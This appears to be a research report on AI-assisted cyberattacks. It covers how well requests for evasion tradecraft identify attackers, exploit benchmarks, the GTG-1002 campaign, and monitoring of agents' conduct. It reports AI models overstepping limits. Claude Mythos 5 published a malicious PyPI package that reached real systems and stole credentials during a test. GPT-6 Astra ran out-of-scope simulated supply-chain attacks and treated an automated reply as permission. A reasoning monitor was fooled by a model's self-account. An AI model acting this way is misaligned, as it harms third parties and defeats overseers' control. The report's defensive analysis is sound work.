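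It is still possible to work out how much the missing number matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- 84.4% of malicious users ask for evasion, as in Anthropic's sample
- 1% of the people who use a model for security work are malicious
- 10% of the legitimate ones also ask for evasion.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 are malicious, and 844 of them ask for tradecraft. The other 99,000 are legitimate, and 9,900 of them also ask. About 8% of the 10,744 people who ask are therefore malicious.

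If only 1% of legitimate users ask, the number of legitimate askers falls to 990 and the malicious share rises to about 46%. In general, with *m* for the malicious share of users, *a* for the share of malicious users who ask and *h* for the share of legitimate users who ask:

malicious share of askers = (*m* × *a*) / (*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *h*)

The table keeps *a* at 84.4% and varies the other two.

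| Malicious share of users | If 10% of legitimate users ask | If 1% ask | If 0.1% ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% | 46% |
| 1% | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 10% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

With the same 84.4% of malicious users asking, the share of askers who are malicious could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%. An error in the 84.4% matters less. If only half of malicious users ask, the 8% estimate of that share falls to about 5% and the 46% estimate to about 34%.

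The result also depends on which legitimate users a developer considers. Suppose that one in a thousand verified testers is malicious and that half of all the testers ask for help evading detection. Only about 0.2% of those who ask would be malicious, so the request would be almost no evidence of malice. A request to disable antivirus software would be much more suspicious from someone who uses a model to build websites.

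Asking for help with lateral movement can be a misleading sign of malice, even though the activity is linked with high risk scores among known attackers. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts involved it. If 10% of legitimate security users asked for it, which is plausible in a group with many penetration testers, someone who asked would be *less* likely to be malicious than the average user. If 1% of all users were malicious, about 0.65% of those who asked would be.

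### Refusing a request and closing an account

If 8% of users who request evasion are malicious, a developer that closed every account after such a request would be wrong about 92% of the time. The request would still raise the chance that the user was malicious from 1% to 8%, which could justify a closer look at the rest of the account.

Refusal is a different decision because it does not accuse anyone. With 9,900 legitimate askers and 844 malicious ones, a blanket refusal turns away about 12 honest people for every attacker. This may be worthwhile if each honest person loses an hour and the attacker loses a tool that would have let them into a hospital's network, but it is harder to defend if the attacker can download something equivalent. If only 1% of legitimate users ask, refusal turns away close to one honest person per attacker and is much easier to justify.

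All these figures count users over time, whereas a classifier usually assesses one request or conversation. The 84.4% includes anyone recorded using Claude for evasion, even if only once among hundreds of ordinary coding tasks. A classifier given only a few of those ordinary tasks might have no evidence that the user was an attacker.

### Reports from Verizon, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

The figures on AI use in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report come from Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm Anthropic's study. The blogger jcmunera (2026) describes the sample as 793 users from March 2025 to February 2026, all of whom had already faced enforcement. That period covers 11 of the 12 months in Anthropic's study.

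In Verizon's analysis, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. Red teams also imitate common attacks, so the technique alone will often not be enough to tell an attacker's request from a tester's.

OpenAI's evidence consists mostly of case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, including scams and influence operations as well as cyber attacks. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and influence operations, so they provide little evidence about tradecraft.

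Two of OpenAI's malware cases do fit Anthropic's account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts that sought help with a remote-access program, password stealers and features to evade detection. The requests were suspicious, but OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their activities outside the conversations, in a Telegram channel for such groups.

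In a case OpenAI calls ScopeCreep, a malware developer asked for help with a C2 server, with weakening Windows' built-in antivirus and with an alert for each new victim. OpenAI says the requests gave it a chance to find and disrupt the project at what looked like an early stage. This is good evidence that tradecraft requests can identify an attacker, at least when several come from one project. It also suggests a drawback of refusing too early, because an attacker who gets no help may take the project to a model that nobody monitors.

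OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns in what attackers do "rather than isolated model interactions". That is sensible, since several weak signals can together be much stronger evidence than any one of them. The gain depends on whether the signals are independent. A red team that asks for evasion will probably ask for C2 as well, so the second request adds less than it would if the two were unrelated.

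Google's reports suggest that many attackers' requests look ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says that attackers' most common use of AI, research and troubleshooting, "mirrors that of standard users". This is consistent with Anthropic's 84.4%, because an attacker who asks a hundred routine questions and one about evasion would count towards both findings.

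Some of the state-backed groups that Google describes asked for help with vulnerabilities and exploits. The hacking group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert while the group researched flaws in routers and other devices. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. A developer that treated only tradecraft as suspicious could have overlooked this work. Google also reported in November that attackers were increasingly using AI to study software updates and build exploits for the flaws those updates fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

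Google also sees demand for evasion. The May report describes two malware families, used against Ukrainian organisations, in which AI-generated filler code disguised the harmful parts. According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), Google also found attackers using AI to make malware harder to detect in its September report.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another case from September, in which a Chinese espionage group could send its questions to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. If an attacker asks one company's model for an exploit and another's for help with evasion, neither company's records will include both requests.

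Microsoft (2026) likewise reports that attackers use AI for reconnaissance, malware development and work inside compromised systems. It estimates that the United States accounts for nearly 25% of the activity it observes, but that geographic share doesn't measure how often attackers ask for tradecraft.

These reports support the claim that attackers want help with evasion, but they do not provide an independent estimate of the 84.4% figure or the missing evidence about honest users.

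### The measurement that would settle it

The share of legitimate security users who ask for evasion is unknown. Campbell and colleagues studied only legitimate users, but they measured how often models refused the students, not how often the students asked for evasion. Their sample would also be a poor guide to professionals, because the competition was about defence.

A developer could use its own records to measure how well requests for tradecraft identify attackers. It would draw a random sample of the people who use its model for security work, including those its safeguards never flagged, and count how many ask for each kind of tradecraft. Reviewers would then have to decide who was malicious without treating a request for evasion as proof, because that would make the result circular. They could rely on outside evidence, such as victims' reports, seized servers or posts on criminal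 forums, and on testers' proof that they had permission.

A quicker method would be to investigate a sample drawn only from people who ask for evasion. The malicious share of that sample would directly estimate the figure in the table, so nobody would need to guess how many users are malicious overall. Some cases would remain undecided, and the developer should publish how many.

Counting classifier flags would not be enough to measure how many honest users want help with evasion. Anthropic has acknowledged that a newer classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Many of the people it flags may never have asked for evasion, so counting them would overstate honest demand. Existing blocks could lower the count, because testers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

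Records from Anthropic's verification programme could partly replace the random sample, because they would show how often approved professionals ask for help with evasion, C2 or lateral movement. But many of these professionals applied because the safeguards were blocking their work, so they probably ask more often than other legitimate users. Their rate would be most useful for deciding what verified testers need, and a rule for everyone else would still require the random sample.

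## Whether exploits or tradecraft are harder for attackers to obtain

Most of the attackers Anthropic banned had asked for help with evasion, but this doesn't show that they lacked other ways to get it. Someone who can download a C2 framework may still ask a model to write one because asking is quicker. A limit on AI assistance prevents the most harm when attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere, so it matters whether exploits or tradecraft are scarcer.

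### What each stage costs without AI

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the stages of an attack that are expensive for people, because AI could save attackers the most there. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the labour and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. They assumed a Google expert of median skill would do the work, and the researchers priced that expert's time at $500,000 a year.

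| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 17.6% |

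Installation (including persistence) and C2 together make up less than a tenth of the cost. A model that refused to help with them would withhold something a competent team can already produce cheaply.

Weaponization is the most expensive stage, but it combines exploits with tradecraft. Rodriguez and colleagues give examples of both, such as using a flaw in a public-facing program and adding encryption to malware, but they don't say how much of the 36% comes from exploits and how much from tradecraft. They list defence evasion among the main difficulties of developing malware but don't treat it as a separate stage.

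The estimates are also for unusual attacks, which the researchers chose for their exceptionally high impact. A beginner would find every stage hard and might divide the effort among the stages quite differently from a Google expert.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents turn known flaws into working exploits. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.

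To succeed, the agent must run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a secret string as proof. A second AI agent then checks that the first used the intended flaw. The main runs had a two-hour limit, and the models' safeguards were off.

| Model | Working exploits | Ordinary programs, V8, kernel | Estimated cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107, 38, 12 | Not given |
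| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71, 27, 22 | About $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38, 15, 1 | About $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12, 2, 1 | About $1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 4, 0, 0 | About $1,400 |

(The last column divides the estimated cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.)

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview wrote more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 but still failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks.

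A cost of $260 is very low for an exploit, but these targets were easier than most real ones. The agents started with an input that triggered the flaw, and in the main runs the researchers turned off standard defences such as ASLR. With those defences on, the models succeeded much less often but still produced some exploits.

In one respect, the score understates what an attacker would gain. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks, including those where it didn't use the intended flaw. A researcher has to exclude those results, but an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

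Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the model on ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley developed. The benchmark contains 41 patched flaws in V8 and gives the model the patch for each. A program checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. V8's sandbox, which limits what a compromised web page can reach, stays on.

Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one succeeded on two flaws when custom software directed it. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked nearly every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt.

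GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench less than four months later, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gives an example of how training data may have inflated that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the drop from 100% may be due to scoring, since the original benchmark credits the best of five attempts. Still, 39% is probably a better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it has not seen.

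Astra scored 42.4% on OpenAI's run of ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited how many tokens (pieces of text) the model could produce but not how long it could take, so these results are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 exploits in two hours.

The Neowin article *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 39.5% for a specialised model that OpenAI released in June to verified defenders only. If the test set-ups were similar, those defenders had a model with most of Astra's ability on this benchmark months before Astra came out.

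### Unknown flaws and OpenAI's Critical threshold

An exploit for an unknown flaw is worth far more to an attacker than one for a known flaw, because system owners can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

This ability alone is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level if the exploits work "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and the model needs no human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the classification within a month.

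OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or direct the research. Astra compromised the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

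Irregular's outside tests had less clear results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

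OpenAI called its own targets hardened but withheld their names and configurations because some systems might still be unpatched, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular's "fully hardened" targets were better protected. One browser and one operating system are also few examples for a threshold that requires "many". The classification is a reasonable precaution, but the published tests do not clearly show that Astra meets the threshold as worded.

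### How well models avoid detection

Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that tests of AI models concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked evasion, obfuscation and persistence. They thought AI showed significant potential in these overlooked areas.

Researchers gave an early Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. It solved 11, including 40% of those on operational security (such as avoiding detection or hiding who was responsible), 30% of those on malware development, and 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers suggested that avoiding detection may have been easier because it relied less on long sequences of exact commands.

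Astra had the opposite strengths in September 2026. On a separate set of 22 challenges, Irregular measured Astra's average success rate at 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% for evasion.

The two sets of challenges differ, so the rise from 40% to 52% may not reflect real progress. Irregular's set is also small, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 22 challenges tested evasion. But exploitation seems to have improved far more than evasion since early 2025. A current model may therefore get into a monitored network more easily than it can stay there unnoticed.

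*BypassGym* (2026) tested this more directly, trying five models against six EDR products with three C2 payloads. Success varied with both the model and the product, so evasion has to suit the victim's security software, much as an exploit has to suit the vulnerable program. This is why Scan4You's customers wanted to check their malware against antivirus products.

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out simulated attacks, found that the agents left traces that common monitoring products can record. It did not measure how many of those traces would set off an alarm, and left that to later research.

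### Network tests with and without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

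The test networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for actions that would normally raise an alarm. A model that is very bad at evading detection could therefore still get full marks. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, but that the tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

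The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and that AISI was building harder tests with active defences. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog had no results from such tests.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them.

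On one military network, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to none. On a company network, the attacker took three times as long to advance and compromised 45% fewer machines. Most of the researchers work for a robotics security company or a business that sells cyber ranges, so they have some interest in showing that defended ranges are useful.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but they do not show how much poor evasion limited the attacker. The defenders also patched vulnerabilities, which can stop even an attacker who evades detection. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need one group of defenders that only patched and another that only monitored for intrusions.

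Detection can also fail to help. A smaller defender model detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than a leading model did, but it did not change the stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker still compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, so better evasion would have gained this attacker very little.

### What AI contributed to documented malware

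Benchmarks measure a model's abilities rather than how criminals use it. Rodriguez and colleagues draw on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts collected. Their examples include adding encryption to existing code for malware, studying how an EDR product works and finding the addresses of administrators on a victim's network.

Many of these requests imply that the user has already done something difficult. A person who wants to add encryption to malware already has the malware, and a person who asks how to list a network's administrators has probably broken into the network. The model saves them time on the next step.

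LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025, uses AI during the attack. According to *BypassGym*, it queries a publicly available model for commands to explore the victim's computer and steal data. LAMEHUG's developers still needed a way to get it onto that computer. Such commands are also fairly basic, so AI may have made LAMEHUG more adaptable without being essential to it.

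AI-generated filler code helped to disguise two malware families that Google found in attacks on Ukrainian organisations, but the attackers presumably supplied the code being disguised. The developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case wanted the AI to provide the tradecraft itself. This developer had a definite plan for the program, which suggests some experience, although a plan is easier to write than a working program.

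None of these cases shows what the attackers would have achieved without AI. They also include only attacks that investigators noticed, so a program that a model had hidden well is less likely to be among them. The evidence so far suggests that models mostly save time for people who already have some skill, but it is too limited to rule out larger effects.

### What attackers can get without a leading model

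Attackers can already get C2 and persistence from red-team tools and remote support software, but evasion is harder to obtain. Criminals could pay for crypting, which disguises malware from antivirus software, until the police seized the services sold alongside AVCheck. That market suggests free tools didn't do the job well, since people rarely pay for something that a free download does well.

Exploits for old, well-known flaws are easy to get too, and they remain useful. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the real harm from vulnerabilities to flaws that already have a patch. But for most catalogued flaws, nobody has published an exploit. Buyers have also paid high prices for new exploits, which is good evidence that they were scarce, at least before models could write them.

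Open-weight models are reducing that scarcity. GLM-5.1 completed only 4 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in May 2026, while the three newer open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested completed most of the risky requests in CyberDualEval. ExploitGym consists mostly of difficult memory-handling flaws, whereas Saebo and colleagues included tasks from hacking competitions and flaws with verified exploits. Open-weight models may therefore be good at easier exploits but still poor at hard ones.

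AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Aspen Digital, the testing company XBOW said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier". Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

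If the gap held at four to seven months, open-weight models should have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at that level to become widely available within six to twelve months. But AISI measured cyber skills in general, and open-weight models could take longer to catch up on hard exploits.

A refusal to write exploits may therefore keep a new ability from most attackers for only a few months. The delay is useful if system owners use it to fix the flaws that the best models have found, but less so for organisations whose systems have gone unpatched for years. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts opportunistic attacks on such organisations.

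Refusing to help with evasion also only delays attackers, because anyone can ask an open-weight model to write code that evades detection. Attackers still have to find out whether the code works against a particular product, and the product's maker can respond with an update.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

A novice lacks nearly everything, including the knowledge to use free tools. Sliver is easy to download but of little use to someone who can't find a way into a network or understand what they see there. Almost any help from a model would make a difference to novices, so refusing to help with either exploits or tradecraft would hinder them. They are also the most likely to choose poorly defended targets, where evasion matters least, so exploits are probably more important to withhold from them, especially exploits for flaws that owners have had little time to patch.

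An established criminal group can get C2 and persistence without AI, and it often gets in with a deceptive email or a stolen password. It then doesn't need an exploit, but it still has to evade the victim's security software long enough to steal or encrypt data. Evasion may be what such a group most lacks, particularly against a company with good monitoring. A new exploit would help it attack many victims at once, as EternalBlue did for WannaCry's developers, but a limit on exploits alone would not affect its usual method.

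States can generally develop both exploits and tradecraft, so a model mainly gives them speed and volume. APT45's thousands of prompts about known flaws suggest that North Korea wants more exploit work than its own specialists can do. A state can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, and IAPS points out that more computing power improves results on complex cyber tasks. Refusals by closed models will therefore probably delay a state at most until open-weight models catch up. Until then, a state gains more from help with unknown flaws than from another C2 server, which its own developers can write.

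## Whether the line holds when an AI agent carries out the attack

A criminal might ask a chatbot for a command-and-control (C2) server to direct compromised computers. An AI agent, a model that runs software tools and chooses its next step from the results, can direct those computers itself. It can log in with a stolen password, search for valuable files, copy them and move on to the next computer, all with programs that are free to download or already installed. Such an intrusion needs little custom malware, so a rule against writing malware may do little to prevent it.

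### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

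The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools that penetration testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. They wrote their own framework to connect Claude to these tools, give it tasks and track the results over several days.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested exploits. A person had to approve starting to use an exploit, trying stolen passwords on other systems, and the final choice of which data to take, but Claude worked alone between these approvals. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

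Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. This method may overstate Claude's share, because Claude could send several requests a second, while a person might take an hour to choose a target and type one line.

Claude also carried out tradecraft without writing much code. It established persistence on one victim's systems by creating an extra user account, which left no malicious file for antivirus to find. Guru and colleagues also record that the group used ordinary remote login, which can perform many of the functions of a C2 program.

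Claude did write custom code to exploit a flaw, so a rule against exploits would have applied fairly early in the attack. A rule against tradecraft might not have applied until Claude created the account or copied the data. Either rule would have worked only if Claude or a classifier had recognised what was happening. The attackers made that difficult by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

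The campaign's ATT&CK profile doesn't stand out either. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as for dozens of medium-risk accounts among the 832 they studied. Some low-risk accounts had more than 30. GTG-1002 nevertheless got the maximum risk score of 100.

Guru and colleagues attribute the score mainly to how the group used an agent to link the stages of an attack, which ATT&CK has no entry for. This is plausible, but clear intent and confirmed victims also add points, so the score alone isn't enough to confirm it. Using an agent was itself common, since 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code.

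### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic's report contains no server addresses, code samples or records of network traffic. Security companies often publish such details, called indicators of compromise, so that others can look for the same intruders. Critics reasonably complained about the omission, because without this evidence outsiders can't check who the attackers were or how much they achieved.

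Critics also asked why a Chinese state group would run a secret operation through an American company's model when it could have used a Chinese one. The group may have thought Claude was better, or it may not have cared much about getting caught. Its methods were noisy, with thousands of requests at the busiest times.

These doubts apply more to the attribution than to the description of Claude's work, which Anthropic could observe directly. But Anthropic could not see what the attackers did without Claude. It found signs that they had passed their access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may have installed custom malware. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can break in and steal data with ordinary tools, but weaker evidence that a long espionage operation can succeed without malware.

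Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

GTG-1002's operators wanted to break into their targets, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems that nobody had meant it to access.

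The model was taking a test in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where it could look.

Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. Instead, the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the security company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases.

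In July, Anthropic reported three such incidents in six test runs. By September, it had found a fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The July and September accounts both give the figure of 15 systems, but the September one adds that Mythos 5 published three versions of the package.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

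The request to Mythos 5 was for a security exercise, and the model itself chose to use a malicious package. A classifier that checked only the request might not have flagged it, because such exercises are common. To stop the attack, a safeguard had to examine what the model wrote or did afterwards.

Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked this incident and the other two main ones. Another set of classifiers, designed to stop dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that used Claude's written reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the package, because it accepted Claude's claim that the environment was simulated. An agent's account of what it is doing is therefore no more reliable than a user's stated purpose.

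### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

The PyPI incident was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install from someone else. AISI has tested how often OpenAI's models try such attacks without permission, in a simulation where they could not harm anyone. It turned off the classifiers that would normally block this activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 was run on a smaller set of tests, so its 0% rate is less informative. Astra put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against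 accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside that list. In some tests, it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

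OpenAI's own tests seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, which gives slightly different figures. There, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

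These results don't contradict AISI's, because the two organisations tested different kinds of shortcut. OpenAI based its test on the break-in at Hugging Face, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning to stay in scope generally. In a September update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

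AISI's results may not carry over to real systems either. Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, and a model might take fewer precautions when it detects one. Still, OpenAI later abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model did not stay within its scope and authorisation reliably enough.

### Tradecraft as something an agent does

If an agent can do what malware does, a developer can watch for those actions as well as for requests to write the code.

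| Tradecraft | As code | As an agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Defence evasion | A module that disables antivirus or hides from it | Turning off a security setting, deleting logs, or imitating an employee's normal activity |
| Obfuscation | A program scrambled so that scanners don't recognise it | Disguising what a change to a program does |
| Persistence | A program that starts again after a reboot | Creating an extra user account |
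| Command and control | A hidden program that takes orders from a server | Running commands on someone else's computer through remote login |
| Self-propagation | A worm | Breaking into one computer after another without a person choosing them |

Log tampering is probably the easiest of these to watch for, because few ordinary tasks require an agent to destroy records of its own activity. A monitor can detect the deletion whether the agent used a custom program or a standard command. The monitor still needs some context, since administrators delete old logs to save space and programmers sometimes clean up the version history of their code.

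A separate incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why context matters. AISI was comparing two simulated networks over 122 runs, using agents that had access to the real internet. DHInsights counts 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious, an agent targeted an open-source project with malicious files, used fake accounts and rewrote code history. Rewriting the history might have looked like routine cleanup if the agent had not also used fake accounts. Willison, a blogger, found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. That is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, but a monitor would still have had plenty of signs to notice in the agent's conduct.

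A monitor can also detect covert control from the agent's actions if it has a list of the systems the agent should be working on. An agent that repeatedly runs commands on any other computer has either made a mistake or begun an intrusion, and in both cases somebody should stop it and investigate.

Self-propagation is harder to separate from lateral movement when an agent carries out the attack. An agent that picks the next computer itself is spreading without a person directing each step, even if it never copies any code. GTG-1002 fell between the two, because a person authorised Claude to use stolen passwords and Claude then decided where to try them. For agents, asking whether the next computer is in scope would make more sense than putting the two in separate categories, which is what Anthropic does for Fable 5.

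Scope also applies when no code spreads by itself. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that the PyPI package could spread on its own, but it reached 15 systems that nobody had chosen as targets.

The quieter forms of evasion are the hardest to recognise from an agent's actions. An agent that works slowly, during office hours and with a real employee's account may take no single action that looks suspicious. Scrambled code may be easier to spot than this behaviour.

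### Who can see the conduct

The company that hosts an agent is in the best position to watch it, because the agent's tool use passes through the company's service. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI warns that these stops will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

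Checking an agent's actions is probably safer than checking its written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in that reasoning. A model that can leave a plan out of its reasoning still has to send a command to carry out the plan.

Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, to build malware and other tools. The victim's security staff cannot observe that stage because they see only what happens on their own network. If the attackers use an open-weight model, no AI company can observe it either.

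Monitoring an agent's actions therefore can't replace a rule about what code a model may write. An AI developer can still interrupt an agent after its first bad action, but it has to refuse to provide a concealed command-and-control (C2) program before the user can copy it.

### When the attack is a lawful test

Authorised testers also use agents that do many of the same things as an attacker's agent. AISI's Zero Energy range, for instance, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, gave it serious defences and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models tested on it had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

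According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models ran experiments on the defences and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The range had automated endpoint protection but no security staff or AI defenders to respond to an alarm, so the results do not show that the models could evade a capable security team. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

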